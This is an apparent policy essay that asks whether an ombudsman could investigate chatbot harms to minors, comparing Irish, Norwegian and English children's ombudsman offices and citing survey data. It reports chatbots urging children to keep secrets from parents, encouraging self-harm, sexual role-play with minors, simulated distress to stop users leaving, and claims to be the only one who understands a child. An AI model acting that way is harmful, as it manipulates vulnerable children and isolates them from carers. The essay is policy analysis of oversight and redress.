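# An AI ombudsman for chatbot harms to minors: whether it could work, and where the comparison with children's ombudsmen fails

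## What a children's ombudsman does, and what an AI ombudsman would do

An ombudsman is an independent public official who examines complaints about how public bodies treat people and recommends remedies. More than 140 states have such an institution, according to *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) by the Venice Commission, the constitutional advisory body of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. A children's ombudsman, called a children's commissioner in some countries, promotes the rights of people under 18 and often examines complaints on their behalf. Norway set up the first such office in 1981.

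An AI ombudsman for minors would be an independent office that could investigate harm that AI systems such as chatbots do to people under 18 and recommend changes, but could not punish anyone. The reasons for giving children their own ombudsman apply fairly well here. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child pointed out in *General Comment No. 2* (2002) that most children have no vote, that adults rarely take their opinions into account, and that they struggle to use the courts. A child with a grievance against a software company is in the same position. When Ireland's government drafted its AI law, the Ombudsman for Children's Office objected in *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) that the draft let people complain to regulators but contained no complaints procedure suited to children.

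### The powers of the existing office

Ireland's office is a convenient model because its statute sets out each power separately. Under the Law Reform Commission's consolidated text of the statute, *Ombudsman for Children Act 2002* (2002), the president appoints the ombudsman after both houses of parliament have voted for the candidate. The term is six years, renewable once, and removal requires another vote of both houses. This protects the ombudsman from a minister who dislikes a finding, but a minister can still stop an investigation into their own department, or a body under it, by sending a written request with reasons. The ombudsman must then lay the request and the reasons before parliament, which can embarrass the minister.

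A child can complain to the ombudsman directly, as can a parent or another adult whose relationship with the child makes them suitable, such as a teacher or doctor. The ombudsman can also open an investigation without a complaint, called an own-initiative investigation, when the circumstances seem to warrant it. This power matters because a seven-year-old in a badly run care home, for example, may not know that there is anything to complain about. The Council of Europe notes that Hungary and Portugal tie the power particularly to the protection of children and other vulnerable groups.

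An ombudsman usually has investigative powers but not enforcement powers. An investigative power is a legal power to demand documents, data, answers or access. The Venice Commission wants every ombudsman to have an enforceable right to all relevant documents and databases, including confidential ones, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adds the power to compel and question witnesses. An enforcement power is a legal power to order a change, impose a fine or stop a service. Without it, an ombudsman can only make a recommendation, which is a published finding of what a body should do, with no penalty for refusing. For example, a school may have to hand over its files but can still ignore what the ombudsman concludes from them.

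The remaining power is publicity. The Irish ombudsman can ask a body to respond by a set date and, if the response is poor, put a special report before parliament. Nobody can sue the ombudsman for defamation over such a report, but anyone it criticises must first have had a chance to see the criticism and answer it.

### The proposed office

An AI ombudsman would do the same job as a children's ombudsman, but with chatbot companies in place of schools or hospitals and as few other changes as possible.

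Anyone under 18 who uses a chatbot could complain, and so could a parent or another suitable adult. The Irish ombudsman has to inform a parent before investigating a child's complaint, and that rule would need rethinking. Informing a parent does little damage in a dispute with a school, but a 15-year-old who has told a chatbot about being gay, or about a violent father, might well decide not to complain if a parent had to be told.

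The office would cover any chatbot that minors use in practice, including those inside social media apps and games. It could demand the chat log (the company's stored record of the conversation), the exact software version and settings in use that day, the company's safety tests, and written answers from staff. It could publish its findings and recommendations, the company's reply or failure to reply, and periodic reports on patterns across complaints. It would withhold the child's identity and, normally, the chat log. It could not order a redesign, fine the company or take the product offline. For any of those, it would have to refer the case to a regulator or leave the family to go to court.

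People who use the phrase "AI ombudsman" often mean a different kind of office. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) urged the British government to explore one that would support people affected by AI and show regulators more of what was going wrong. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute said the office would help people resolve complaints and, where that failed, direct them to the right regulator, which is closer to an advice service than an investigator. Yet Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues* described the same proposal as a body to regulate disputes and compared it to one in finance. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has much more power than an advice service, because its decision binds the firm once the customer accepts it. Researchers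 at the University of California, Berkeley proposed an ombudsman that would investigate complaints and monitor problems, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022), but regulators would appoint it, which leaves its independence from them in doubt.

Some proposed offices would do part of the job under another name. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill that Julie Won introduced in May, would create an AI oversight office to take complaints and recommend enforcement action. The office would sit inside the city's consumer protection department, whose head would appoint its director. This would put it closer to people who can act on its advice, but make it less independent. Hayes, in a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, proposes an independent oversight body and legal duties on chatbot design. In Britain, the Joint Committee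 on Human Rights went well beyond an ombudsman in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calling for a new regulator and strong sanctions. Three former US federal officials, Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, listed six interventions for lawmakers and enforcers to consider in *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, from an outright ban to protection for whistleblowers. They did not include an ombudsman, but gave no argument against one.

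### How a chatbot produces a reply

Anyone investigating a chatbot has to know how it produces its replies. A chatbot uses a large language model, a mathematical function that a company has fitted to an enormous quantity of text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Nobody writes the replies in advance. After the first round of training, the company adjusts the model further, partly using human ratings of its answers. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, traces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what users believe at the expense of accuracy, to this later training.

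When a teenager types a message, the company's software builds a longer text around it. The text starts with hidden instructions, which engineers call a system prompt. In a companion app, these might describe a character with a name, a personality and a romantic interest in the user. The software may then add notes or extracts from earlier chats, called memory, followed by the current conversation, ending with the new message. It passes all of this to the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software picks a word at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

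Chance therefore affects every word. Suppose the reply so far is "You should" and the model gives "tell" a probability of 70%, "hide" 1%, and spreads the rest over other words. If the same conversation is run many times, most replies will continue with something harmless, but about one in a hundred will continue with "hide", and every later word in that reply will depend on it.

Safety filters are separate checks that may block the teenager's message before it reaches the model, or replace a reply with a refusal or a helpline number before it reaches the screen. Filters miss things, and according to JCOTS, some research suggests that very long conversations can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail.

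Companies keep swapping in new models, editing the hidden instructions and retuning the filters, so the chatbot a child used in March may have little in common with the one offered under the same name in September. JCOTS warns that, for this reason, findings from different dates are not always comparable. It also describes a "black box" problem, in which even the developers often cannot establish why a model produced a given sentence. The company chooses the training, the instructions, the filters and the release date, but not the individual sentences the chatbot produces.

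### General and companion chatbots

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a conversational AI product with many uses. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed to act as a friend, partner or character. Many of the bills that American states considered in 2026 apply specifically to companion chatbots.

JCOTS considers the distinction between companion and general chatbots useless for policy because teenagers ignore it. It cites a 2025 British survey of AI companion use among 13- to 17-year-olds, in which ChatGPT was the favourite "companion", at 78%. An office that covered only companion products would miss most of what it was set up to examine. The distinction is still relevant to risk, however. The same study includes a comparison of responses to adolescent mental health emergencies, in which general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and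 companion chatbots only 22.2% of the time. An ombudsman's remit should therefore cover both kinds, though it should probably look at companion products first.

### The harms that families allege

Complaints about chatbots and minors fall mostly into five groups.

- Bad responses to self-harm and eating disorders. The chatbot may encourage the behaviour, supply methods or extreme diets, or brush the subject aside. Firmino and Vosloo (2025), in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, mention reports of companion bots dismissing a teenager's suicidal thoughts. JCOTS describes an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 users: when they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. All 19 had already reported severe psychological harm from chatbots, so these are not rates for ordinary users.
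- Sexual role-play. Here the fault can lie in a written rule. Nguyen and colleagues recall that Reuters uncovered an internal Meta policy that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors.
- Emotional dependence. A child may withdraw from other people, or grieve when an update changes the character. Some products make leaving harder by answering a goodbye with simulated distress.
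- Encouragement of secrecy, as when a chatbot urges a child to keep the relationship, or a plan, from parents.
- Misuse of private disclosures. Children tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and a company can store them, train new models on them, or use them to keep the child talking.

It is much less certain how often chatbots cause these harms, rather than being used by children who were already in trouble. JCOTS finds a growing number of correlations but little causal evidence that would generalise to whole populations. It also reports studies, mostly small and short, in which users felt less lonely or less depressed. An ombudsman could take up one child's case without settling the general question, but would face the same uncertainty when making a finding.

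### An invented case in five stages

Suppose a mother finds a message from a companion chatbot on her 14-year-old daughter's phone: "Let's keep our chats between us. Your mum wouldn't understand." The girl has been talking to the character for four months. The mother wants to know how this could happen, and she wants it to stop. An ombudsman handles such a case in five stages: complaint, admissibility, evidence, finding and recommendation.

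The complaint comes first, and it depends on somebody noticing the harm. When a school excludes a child, it sends a letter and several adults know. The chatbot's message reached only the girl, and it was a request to tell nobody. If she had kept the secret a little more carefully, there would be no complaint. An ombudsman could investigate on its own initiative, but it would still need some reason to start. It may also be unclear who speaks for the child, since the mother may want the whole log read while her daughter wants none of it read. Irish law requires the ombudsman to give the child's wishes due consideration in the light of age and understanding, and a 14-year-old's wishes ought to carry considerable weight. The Ombudsman for Children's Office, in *Our complaints process*, also advises families to try the organisation itself first by talking to it, keeping any documents or emails,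 and then using its formal complaints channel. With a chatbot company, that could mean a web form and an automated answer.

At the admissibility stage, the ombudsman asks whether the office may examine the complaint, and in Ireland today the case would end here. In a leaflet for children, the Ombudsman for Children's Office (2021) lists "the way a private business, such as a shop, treats you" among the things children cannot complain to it about. A new statute could change that. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child already wants such institutions to protect children in relation to "all relevant public and private entities". The Venice Commission, however, extends an ombudsman's mandate to private firms only where they provide general interest or public services, and a companion chatbot hardly fits that description.

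The admissibility test also assumes that somebody took an action, and a wider remit would not change that. Under the Law Reform Commission's text of the Irish Act, the ombudsman asks whether an administrative action had one of seven faults, among them lack of proper authority, irrelevant grounds, and negligence or carelessness. No employee decided to send the girl that message, but the ombudsman could treat the company's choices as the action: the instructions it wrote for the character, the filter it did or did not build, and the decision to release. It helps that the Act counts a failure to act as an action. But the ombudsman may face two companies, one that built the model and one that turned it into a character, each blaming the other. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability down to the firms that deploy their systems.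 And if the family has already gone to court, the Irish Act bars an investigation unless special circumstances justify one.

In a dispute with a school, a children's ombudsman often has two people's conflicting memories of a conversation, whereas an AI ombudsman may have a complete, verbatim log with timestamps. But the log doesn't explain why the chatbot produced a particular reply. A children's ombudsman can ask a social worker for reasons and test the answer against the case notes, on the assumption that whoever acted can explain the act. A chatbot's explanation of an earlier reply is just more generated text. The company may not be able to explain the reply either. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain an automated decision often does not hold the evidence it would need. If the company has kept the same version of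 the chatbot, the ombudsman could ask it to rerun the recorded conversation to see how often similar replies appear.

The fourth stage is the finding. To begin an investigation, the Irish ombudsman needs only to think that an action "has or may have" adversely affected a child. The ombudsman can make a recommendation only if it appears that the action did so and that it had one of the seven faults. Both tests assume an event that someone can judge by itself. Suppose the company shows that messages urging secrecy turn up in one conversation in 50,000. On a service with five million conversations a day, that is a hundred a day. If a teacher told one pupil to keep secrets from her mother, the school would not defend itself by citing how rarely this happens. But no company can promise that a system which draws its words by chance will never produce a bad sentence, and there is no settled standard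 for how rare such sentences must be. The effect on the girl is also hard to isolate, because she may have been pulling away from her mother before she opened the app. A finding about the company's practice, for instance that it never tested its characters for encouraging secrecy, would be easier to support than one about a single message.

The ombudsman's last step is to make a recommendation. In Ireland, the ombudsman can recommend that a body reconsider the matter, remedy the adverse effect, or give its reasons. A school can do all of this, and a remedy such as taking a child back lasts. A chatbot company can't remove a single sentence from what its model might say. It can rewrite the character's instructions or add a filter, which will make such messages rarer for every user but may also spoil harmless conversations (a child planning a surprise party, say), and the next model may undo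 the repair. The ombudsman would have to ask for a lasting measure, such as a test that every new release must pass. Meanwhile the product stays on the market, since under the Irish Act an investigation does not affect the validity of the action being investigated. The final sanction, a critical report to parliament, relies on the body needing parliament for its money or reputation. A company with its headquarters abroad and most of its customers elsewhere may not need parliament for either.

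## The record of existing children's ombudsman offices

Norway created the first children's ombudsman in 1981, eight years before the UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child. *Championing Children's Rights* (Sedletzki, 2013), a study for the UN children's agency UNICEF, counted more than 200 such offices in over 70 countries, including regional offices and children's departments inside general human rights bodies. In the vast majority of cases, the country had ratified the Convention before creating the office. The offices spread fastest in Europe, where the network of children's ombudsmen began with 10 members in 1997 and had 44, in 34 countries, by 2023.

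The Convention does not mention an ombudsman, but the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors it, argued in General Comment No. 2 that a state's commitment to implement the Convention includes setting up an independent body to monitor implementation. The committee said parliament should create this body by statute, or preferably in the constitution, and fund it without using the money to control it. The body must be able to consider complaints from children themselves. It should also be able to mediate, bring court cases in its own name, and join other people's cases to advise the judge on children's rights. It should have private access to children in care and report directly to the public and to parliament, which should debate its work every year. A country short of money can instead put a children's section inside a general human rights body.

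This is guidance, and many offices fall short of it, including the one in Norway.

### What the offices can do

Norway's ombudsman has strong powers to obtain information. The 1981 Act gives the office unrestricted access to every public and private institution for children (Ombudsperson for Children, 1981, English translation). Those institutions and all public authorities must give it the information it needs, even if that information is confidential. It can also demand information and records from anyone else to check whether laws protecting children are being followed. If someone disputes a demand, a district court decides.

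Under that wording, the office could probably demand records from a chatbot company if a Norwegian law protecting children applied to the company and a Norwegian court had jurisdiction over it. This is close to the investigative power an AI ombudsman would need, and it was law long before chatbots became a concern.

But the government's instructions to the Norwegian office, which CRIN's *Norway* (1981) reproduces as they stood in 1998, give it no authority to decide cases or set aside official decisions. Anyone can bring it a problem, but it has to pass most complaints about how an authority applied the law to parliament's general ombudsman, and turn away most disputes between children and their parents. The Ombudsperson for Children still says on its website that it cannot override a school, a social welfare authority or a court. According to CRIN's *NORWAY*, the UN committee regretted that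 later reforms had not given the office the power to receive children's complaints.

Norway's permission rule would suit an AI ombudsman better than the Irish duty to inform a parent. Under its instructions, the Norwegian office needs a child's permission before it takes up a case that an adult brings about that child. Depending on the child's age, it may also need the guardian's permission. It can go ahead without either if there is good reason. In the invented case of the mother who found a chatbot's message on her daughter's phone, the daughter would have a say before anyone opened the chat log.

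Most European offices take complaints, unlike Norway's. For *Independent Children's Rights Institutions* (2023), Kilkelly, Klep and Paul sent a questionnaire to all 44 members of the European network and received 35 replies. The network commissioned the study, and the researchers took each office's description of its own powers at face value. The table compares their counts with the Norwegian rules.

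| Power | Norway's office | European offices reporting the power, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive complaints from children themselves | Anyone can raise a case, but the office cannot decide it | 28 |
| Demand documents | Yes, including from private parties when checking that people obey laws protecting children | No count |
| Investigate private bodies | Access to private institutions for children, and the power to demand documents | 15 |
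| Start legal action on a child's behalf | None in the Act | 7 |
| Join a court case as a third party | None in the Act | 13 |
| Impose sanctions for violations of children's rights | None in the Act | 1 |

Six offices reported having no power to receive complaints of any kind. *Understanding the impact of independent human rights institutions for children* (Imanian and Thomas, 2019) examines one such office closely, without naming the country. The office's staff did not want the power at the time. Taking complaints would have required a lot of groundwork and more people than the handful they had. They preferred to advise the country's parliamentary ombudsman on how to question children, and to press for hotlines and law centres.

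Only one office in the survey can punish anyone. An AI ombudsman that could recommend but not order would therefore be normal by European standards, though some existing offices are unhappy with their limited powers. One told Kilkelly and colleagues that it could not enforce its findings, had no right to enter residential homes without consent, and had written to service providers who didn't answer.

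The figure for private bodies is more encouraging. If 15 offices can already investigate them, a remit over companies would not be entirely new. But these "private bodies" could be private children's homes rather than software companies, and the researchers mention commercial bodies among those that offices often cannot examine. Ireland is an example of where the boundary tends to fall.

### Ireland's remit and caseload

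Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office has two functions, according to its *Protecting the rights of children in Ireland*. It promotes the rights and welfare of everyone under 18, and it investigates complaints about services that public organisations provide to children. The 2002 Act also lets it investigate complaints about schools and about voluntary hospitals, which charities or religious bodies own but the state largely funds.

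*Children's Rights in the Balance* (2026), the office's annual report for 2025, lists 1,552 individual complaints. It also gives a higher total of 1,778, apparently because it counts a complaint about two bodies twice. Education accounted for 31%, Tusla (the state's child and family agency) for 20%, and children's health services for 14%. Some people had used AI to write their complaints, and the office found that these took longer to process.

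About one complaint in seven was outside the office's remit. These included complaints about private crèches and pre-schools, which parents submit year after year even though the office cannot examine them. An AI ombudsman should also expect complaints outside its remit, because parents whose child has come to harm will not first work out whether the product was a companion chatbot, a general chatbot or a game with a chatbot in it.

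Parents made 81% of the complaints and children 4%, up from 3% the year before. Children made only 60 to 70 complaints that year, although the office has existed for two decades and visits schools to explain its work. A 17-year-old in state care complained that Children's Health Ireland, a hospital body, was taking too long to answer her. The hospital body told the office that hers was the first complaint it had ever received directly from a child.

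The remit of the Ombudsman for Children's Office extends somewhat beyond the public sector. In November 2024 it took up a complaint against an approved housing body, an independent non-profit organisation that provides social housing. Two children, aged five and six, were living with mould, exposed wiring and no hot water. The housing body accepted that the complaint had merit and promised progress within weeks, but had not done the repairs by January. The office's staff visited the flat in February, found it "deplorable", and asked for a meeting, which the housing body's chief executive attended. By June the family had hot water and a schedule for the other work.

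The Irish ombudsman can already pursue a private organisation that does work the state would otherwise have to do, but a chatbot company does no such work. The housing body also had a reason to send its chief executive to the meeting, because it wanted to keep working with local authorities.

### A complaint about a school

Another case in the same annual report shows how a full investigation works. Adam, as the office calls him, was 11 when a member of staff at his primary school saw a teacher touch him inappropriately in a corridor. The principal took advice from the school's trustees and the chair of its board of management, and spoke to the teacher. The school did not notify Tusla or tell Adam's mother about the incident until staff had raised two more concerns about the same teacher over the following months. Tusla and the police investigated the teacher.

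Adam's mother complained to the board about the delay. The board replied that it had followed the school's and the education department's policies and was closing her complaint. It also pointed out that the staff member who saw the incident had not reported it in writing.

She went to the ombudsman. The office first spoke and wrote to the board, which is as far as most complaints need to go. The board's answers did not satisfy the office, so it opened a statutory investigation under the 2002 Act. Its staff met Adam and his mother, and interviewed several school staff and the chair of the board.

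Meanwhile, the chair stood down. The patron (the body, often a church, under whose authority an Irish school operates) appointed a new one, who asked the ombudsman's staff what their concerns were. The board then reconsidered and fully accepted that the mother's complaints had merit. The new chair met her to express the board's regret, confirmed it in writing, and arranged training in child protection and complaint handling. The office discontinued the investigation with the mother's agreement.

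The ombudsman got an admission, an expression of regret and a change of practice without publishing a finding or making a formal recommendation. The board had already dismissed a polite complaint, but it gave way after people from outside started interviewing its staff. This is the best argument for giving an AI ombudsman investigative powers, even if it has no enforcement powers.

The change of chair makes the case harder to interpret. The office does not claim that its investigation caused the old chair to leave, and a different chair might have conceded anyway. A company also might not replace a stubborn executive, whereas the school had a patron with the authority to appoint someone else and other schools to consider.

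### Evaluations

Almost everything above comes from the offices themselves, and there is much less evidence from anyone else. In 2012, Imanian and Thomas sent a questionnaire to the 42 offices then in the European network. Of the 28 that replied, 14 had never had an evaluation of any kind. Eight of those 14 were less than about six years old, which is a reasonable explanation. The older ones mostly blamed a lack of money and staff. The situation had improved only somewhat by 2023, when half the offices surveyed by Kilkelly and colleagues said that an outside body assessed their impact.

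The toughest evaluation is of the Children's Commissioner for England. In 2010, while the government was looking for public bodies to abolish, the education secretary asked John Dunford to review the office. *Review of the Office of the Children's Commissioner (England)* (Dunford, 2010) drew on more than 200 responses from adults and organisations and over 700 from children. Dunford also visited the commissioners in the rest of the United Kingdom and in Ireland, and commissioned an international comparison from Loughborough University.

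The commissioner had been at work for nearly six years when 176 respondents were asked how much impact the office had had on children's lives. They answered as follows.

| Impact | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Significant | 5% |
| Quite significant | 12% |
| Some | 19% |
| Very little or none | 31% |
| Not sure | 33% |

These people chose to respond, and many worked with children, so they probably knew more about the commissioner than most people did. Of the 707 children who answered a separate questionnaire, 156 had heard of the commissioner and 60 could correctly describe the job. Awareness among children in general was probably lower, because only 9% of pupils aged 11 to 16 had heard of the office in a survey two years earlier. Dunford concluded that the office had had a negligible effect on the vast majority of children and had not given value for money.

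The commissioner did have successes. After using a power of entry to inspect Yarl's Wood, an immigration removal centre, the commissioner reported that children were living there in prison-like conditions. The government then announced that it would stop detaining children for immigration purposes. A report on children in adult psychiatric wards led to a change in the law. The commissioner also campaigned against "mosquito" alarms, which emit a high-pitched sound that only young people can hear, and several supermarket chains banned them from their premises. The alarm campaign is the closest to the chatbot problem because the commissioner could not order supermarkets to do anything. But a supermarket can turn off an alarm quickly and at almost no cost, whereas a company that makes its chatbot less engaging may lose customers.

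Dunford blamed much of the disappointment on the law, which gave the commissioner no duty to promote and protect children's rights and required the commissioner to consult a minister before opening an inquiry. The law seems to be only part of the explanation, because Dunford also found that the commissioners in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar powers and resources but commanded more respect, since they knew the subject and spoke from evidence. In England, commissioners had made unsupported public claims, and the office had rebranded itself as "11 Million", which made it look like another children's charity. An AI ombudsman with adequate legal powers could fail in the same way, for example by condemning a product based on a few screenshots.

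Dunford's review recommended keeping the office and strengthening it with a single seven-year term, reports made directly to parliament, and the ability to investigate individual cases with wider significance. It also warned against letting casework overwhelm the office. The same limit would make sense for an AI ombudsman, because a chatbot can have millions of young users and an office with a few dozen staff could not investigate every bad conversation.

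The UNICEF study is much broader but tests much less. It describes well how the offices work, but it is weak evidence of whether they succeed. Sedletzki and colleagues surveyed offices in Europe, the Americas, Australia and New Zealand in 2007 and 2008 and received 66 replies, from nearly everyone they had asked. They also reviewed statutes, annual reports and academic work, and visited some countries. Sedletzki concluded that the offices get results through "soft power", meaning the ability to publish, bring people together, mediate and persuade, and that governments and parliaments too often ignore their recommendations. The study acknowledges that offices tend to describe their own work favourably, and that it features most the offices that publish most. A former Norwegian children's ombudsman initiated the study, and Norway and Sweden were its main funders.

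Imanian and Thomas tried to gauge results by asking each of 28 offices where it expected to have an impact and where it thought it had had one. Twelve offices expected to influence law and policy, and 17 reported that they had. Seventeen expected to improve children's protection and services, but only 10 reported success. Ten expected to have an impact on children's participation in decisions, and three reported one. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have misunderstood the questions, and that some kinds of impact may be easier to achieve than others.

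After the survey, the researchers held interviews at two offices and with people who dealt with those offices, including officials, charities and a few young people. Both offices had volunteered, and the researchers chose a method that looks for an organisation's strengths because offices had told them they feared being judged as failures. This probably made the conversations franker, but it also means the case studies cannot show that a typical office works.

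### Who gets the credit

In all the evaluations, it is rarely possible to know whether a law changed because an ombudsman asked for it. Charities, journalists, opposition politicians and civil servants have usually asked for the same change. Reforms also take years, and a different government may be in office by the time they happen. The coalition that made the decision on Yarl's Wood, for example, had taken office in 2010. It may have acted because of the commissioner's report, or it might have acted anyway.

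The offices are aware of this, and it affects how they write about themselves. In a 2026 press release, the Ombudsman for Children's Office listed recent policy changes in Ireland, including support for child defendants in court, which it described as "an issue we raised following our work with children" at a detention centre. The wording mentions the office's work alongside the reform without claiming that one led to the other.

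Governments don't often record that an ombudsman's criticism changed their minds. Documents do occasionally link a change in law to someone's recommendations. The official notes to the Children and Families Act 2014, *Part 6*, state that its changes to the English commissioner's role carry out Dunford's recommendations. But Dunford was not an ombudsman; he was a reviewer the government had appointed to advise it on that one office.

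The offices' defenders reply that the question is based on a misunderstanding of what the offices do. Sedletzki describes them as the "oil in the machine" because they help schools, courts, ministries and charities to take children into account, so any success should have several contributors. Imanian and Thomas add that an office's impact depends so heavily on its country, budget and powers that standard indicators are of limited use, and that evaluators should work out with each office what it was trying to do. They give the example of an ombudsman who worked with the country's consumer ombudsman on how companies treat children as customers, after which parliament added specific protection for children to the law. It wouldn't be very useful to ask which of the two ombudsmen deserves the credit.

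This is a reasonable reply, but if an office can share the credit for every success and blame its circumstances for every failure, no result could count against it, and a finance minister could fairly ask what the money is for. Some defenders also argue that children need such an office. Dunford thought England should keep a commissioner despite the poor record, for much the same reasons as the UN committee gives, such as children's lack of a vote. Those are good reasons to want an office that works, but they don't show that the present one works.

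Individual complaints offer firmer evidence because the child's situation can be compared before and after the office acts. Imanian and Thomas noticed that offices that handle complaints tend to judge themselves by that work, since the results are concrete and easy to count. One Irish case is an especially clear example. A ten-year-old boy, whom the Ombudsman for Children's Office calls Zach, has quadriplegia and does his schoolwork with an eye-tracking system and a joystick that he controls with his mouth. His school reassigned the only assistant trained to help him use this equipment. His mother spent the summer trying to find a solution, without success. Zach wrote to the ombudsman, the office wrote to the school, and the school gave him his assistant back until it could train a replacement. Something else might have led the school to change its decision in those weeks, but no other explanation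 is obvious.

To show that it is useful, an AI ombudsman should take individual complaints and publish their outcomes. Of the 29 existing offices that answered Kilkelly and colleagues' question about this, eight said they do not publish the outcomes of the complaints they examine.

### Offices built for public administration

Zach's case also depended on the school having a reason for its decision that it could explain and reconsider, which would be missing from a complaint about a chatbot. The ombudsman's staff asked the school to show how it had considered his best interests, why it had not considered professional advice about his needs, and which policies applied. The school replied that it normally moved assistants every year or two so that staff could develop and pupils could become more independent before secondary school. The office pointed out that Zach's needs were not going to diminish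 and that the school appeared to have planned no handover. Once this was explained, the school could see that its reason didn't fit Zach.

At other times the files are enough to show what went wrong. An 11-year-old autistic boy, called Eoin in the annual report, had received no help from either of the two health services that might have been responsible for him. The ombudsman's staff contacted both. One had sent an invitation to speech and language sessions, probably to the wrong address, and had closed his referral when the family didn't reply. Nobody had meant to deny him help. The office could find the mistake because the service had recorded each step.

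The method has limits even in the public sector. Two families complained to the Irish office that their children, who had severe intellectual disabilities, could not get disabled parking permits. The organisation that issues the permits had applied the law correctly, so the ombudsman could find no maladministration and could only ask the transport minister to change the rules. The minister's officials promised to consider it. A chatbot company could put an ombudsman in a similar position by showing that it had followed its own safety policy exactly, even if any fault lay in the policy the company had written.

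Most children's ombudsmen work this way, by examining the file and the reasons behind a decision. This is the first place where the comparison with an AI ombudsman fails. Zach's school had decided to move his assistant and could explain why. Nobody at a chatbot company decides what the chatbot says to a particular girl, so there are no reasons to ask for and no mislaid letter to find. The company did make earlier decisions about the product, but they concerned millions of users at once, and private companies have no general duty to record their reasons, whereas public bodies often do.

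## Surveys: whether children and parents would bring complaints about chatbots

Most cases a children's ombudsman handles begin with a complaint, usually from a parent. This works fairly well for schools and hospitals, but parents are much less likely to find out what a chatbot has written to their child.

Surveys give a rough idea of how often something goes wrong between children and chatbots, and whether the children tell anyone. They cannot establish how many families would complain to an AI ombudsman, because the office does not exist yet.

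### How many children use chatbots

About eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), from the Irish online safety organisation Children of the Digital Age, specifies that 81% of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that the 81% covers ages 11 to 17. If so, the figure for ages 8 to 17 is probably lower, since younger children use chatbots less.

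Other British figures are lower. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that 60% of the teenagers the polling company Survation interviewed currently use generative AI. In an earlier Ofcom report, which DIGIT summarised, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they use AI. Much of the gap could come from the wording of the questions, because a child who tried ChatGPT once in June counts as a user in Ofcom's newer survey but might not say that they "use AI".

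For *Talking to machines* (2026), Herbert, Lister and colleagues surveyed 1,950 children in Australia for the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. They asked each child which products on a list they had ever used. 78% said they had used an AI assistant, the researchers' term for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 8% said they had used a companion chatbot.

In the same survey, 79% of Australian children had used an AI assistant or an AI companion, and nearly all of them had used an assistant. People often repeat the figure as the share who have used companions, which is about a tenth as large. The mistake is easy to make because eSafety quoted the 79% in a statement about the dangers of four companion apps.

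The American figures come from a nationally representative survey of young people by the charity Common Sense Media. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65% of those surveyed had used AI in their free time, and 77% of the teenagers had.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Ofcom, August–September 2026 | Internet users aged 8 to 17 | Any AI chatbot in the past six months | 81% |
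| UK, Forrest, published October 2026 | 2,087 teenagers | Currently using generative AI | 60% |
| Australia, Herbert and colleagues, February–March 2026 | 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 | Ever using a general chatbot | 78% |
| Australia, same survey | The same children | Ever using a companion chatbot | 8% |
| US, Youth AI Safety Institute, published October 2026 | 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 | Ever using AI in free time | 65% |

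### What children discuss and what parents know

Children use chatbots mainly for practical things. In Ofcom's survey, 53% of users mentioned schoolwork and only 9% mentioned company or having someone to talk to. The 9% probably leaves out a lot of private conversation because, as Children of the Digital Age points out, a child who asks a chatbot for advice may not think of that as companionship. Reporting on the same survey, bdnews24.com (2026) adds that just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had done some kind of role-play with a chatbot.

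The Australian researchers asked about particular activities, and 54% of users had used a chatbot for something personal. A third had asked what to do in a situation, 22% had talked about their feelings or problems, and 20% had asked for advice about mental health or wellbeing. Narrower questions produce much smaller numbers. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) describes research in England in which nearly 3% of adolescents had used chatbots for mental health support, mostly in addition to other help.

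General chatbots account for most of these personal conversations because many more children use them. Half of the Australian children who had used a general chatbot had done so for a personal reason. These conversations tend to start after a child has used the chatbot for a while. Among children who had discussed personal things with ChatGPT, only 9% did so the first time they used it, and 35% did so only after using it "lots of times". A parent who watched only the first few homework sessions would have seen no reason to worry.

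Herbert and colleagues recruited the children through their parents, so they could compare what each parent knew with what the child reported. Among parents whose child had used a general chatbot, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of parents whose child had used a companion chatbot. The second figure comes from only about 150 families, and both are probably higher than they would be among all parents, since these parents had agreed to let a researcher ask their child about AI. Parents who know that their child uses ChatGPT may also not know what the child discusses with it.

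### When something goes wrong

Of the Australian users, 20% had experienced at least one interaction that the researchers classed as potentially inappropriate or harmful. For 8%, a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. For 5%, it had suggested that it was the only one who really understood them, and for 4% it had suggested that doing something bad for their body was okay. Among teenagers, 7% had received nude or sexual images or had a sexual conversation, though the researchers did not know whether the teenagers had asked for this.

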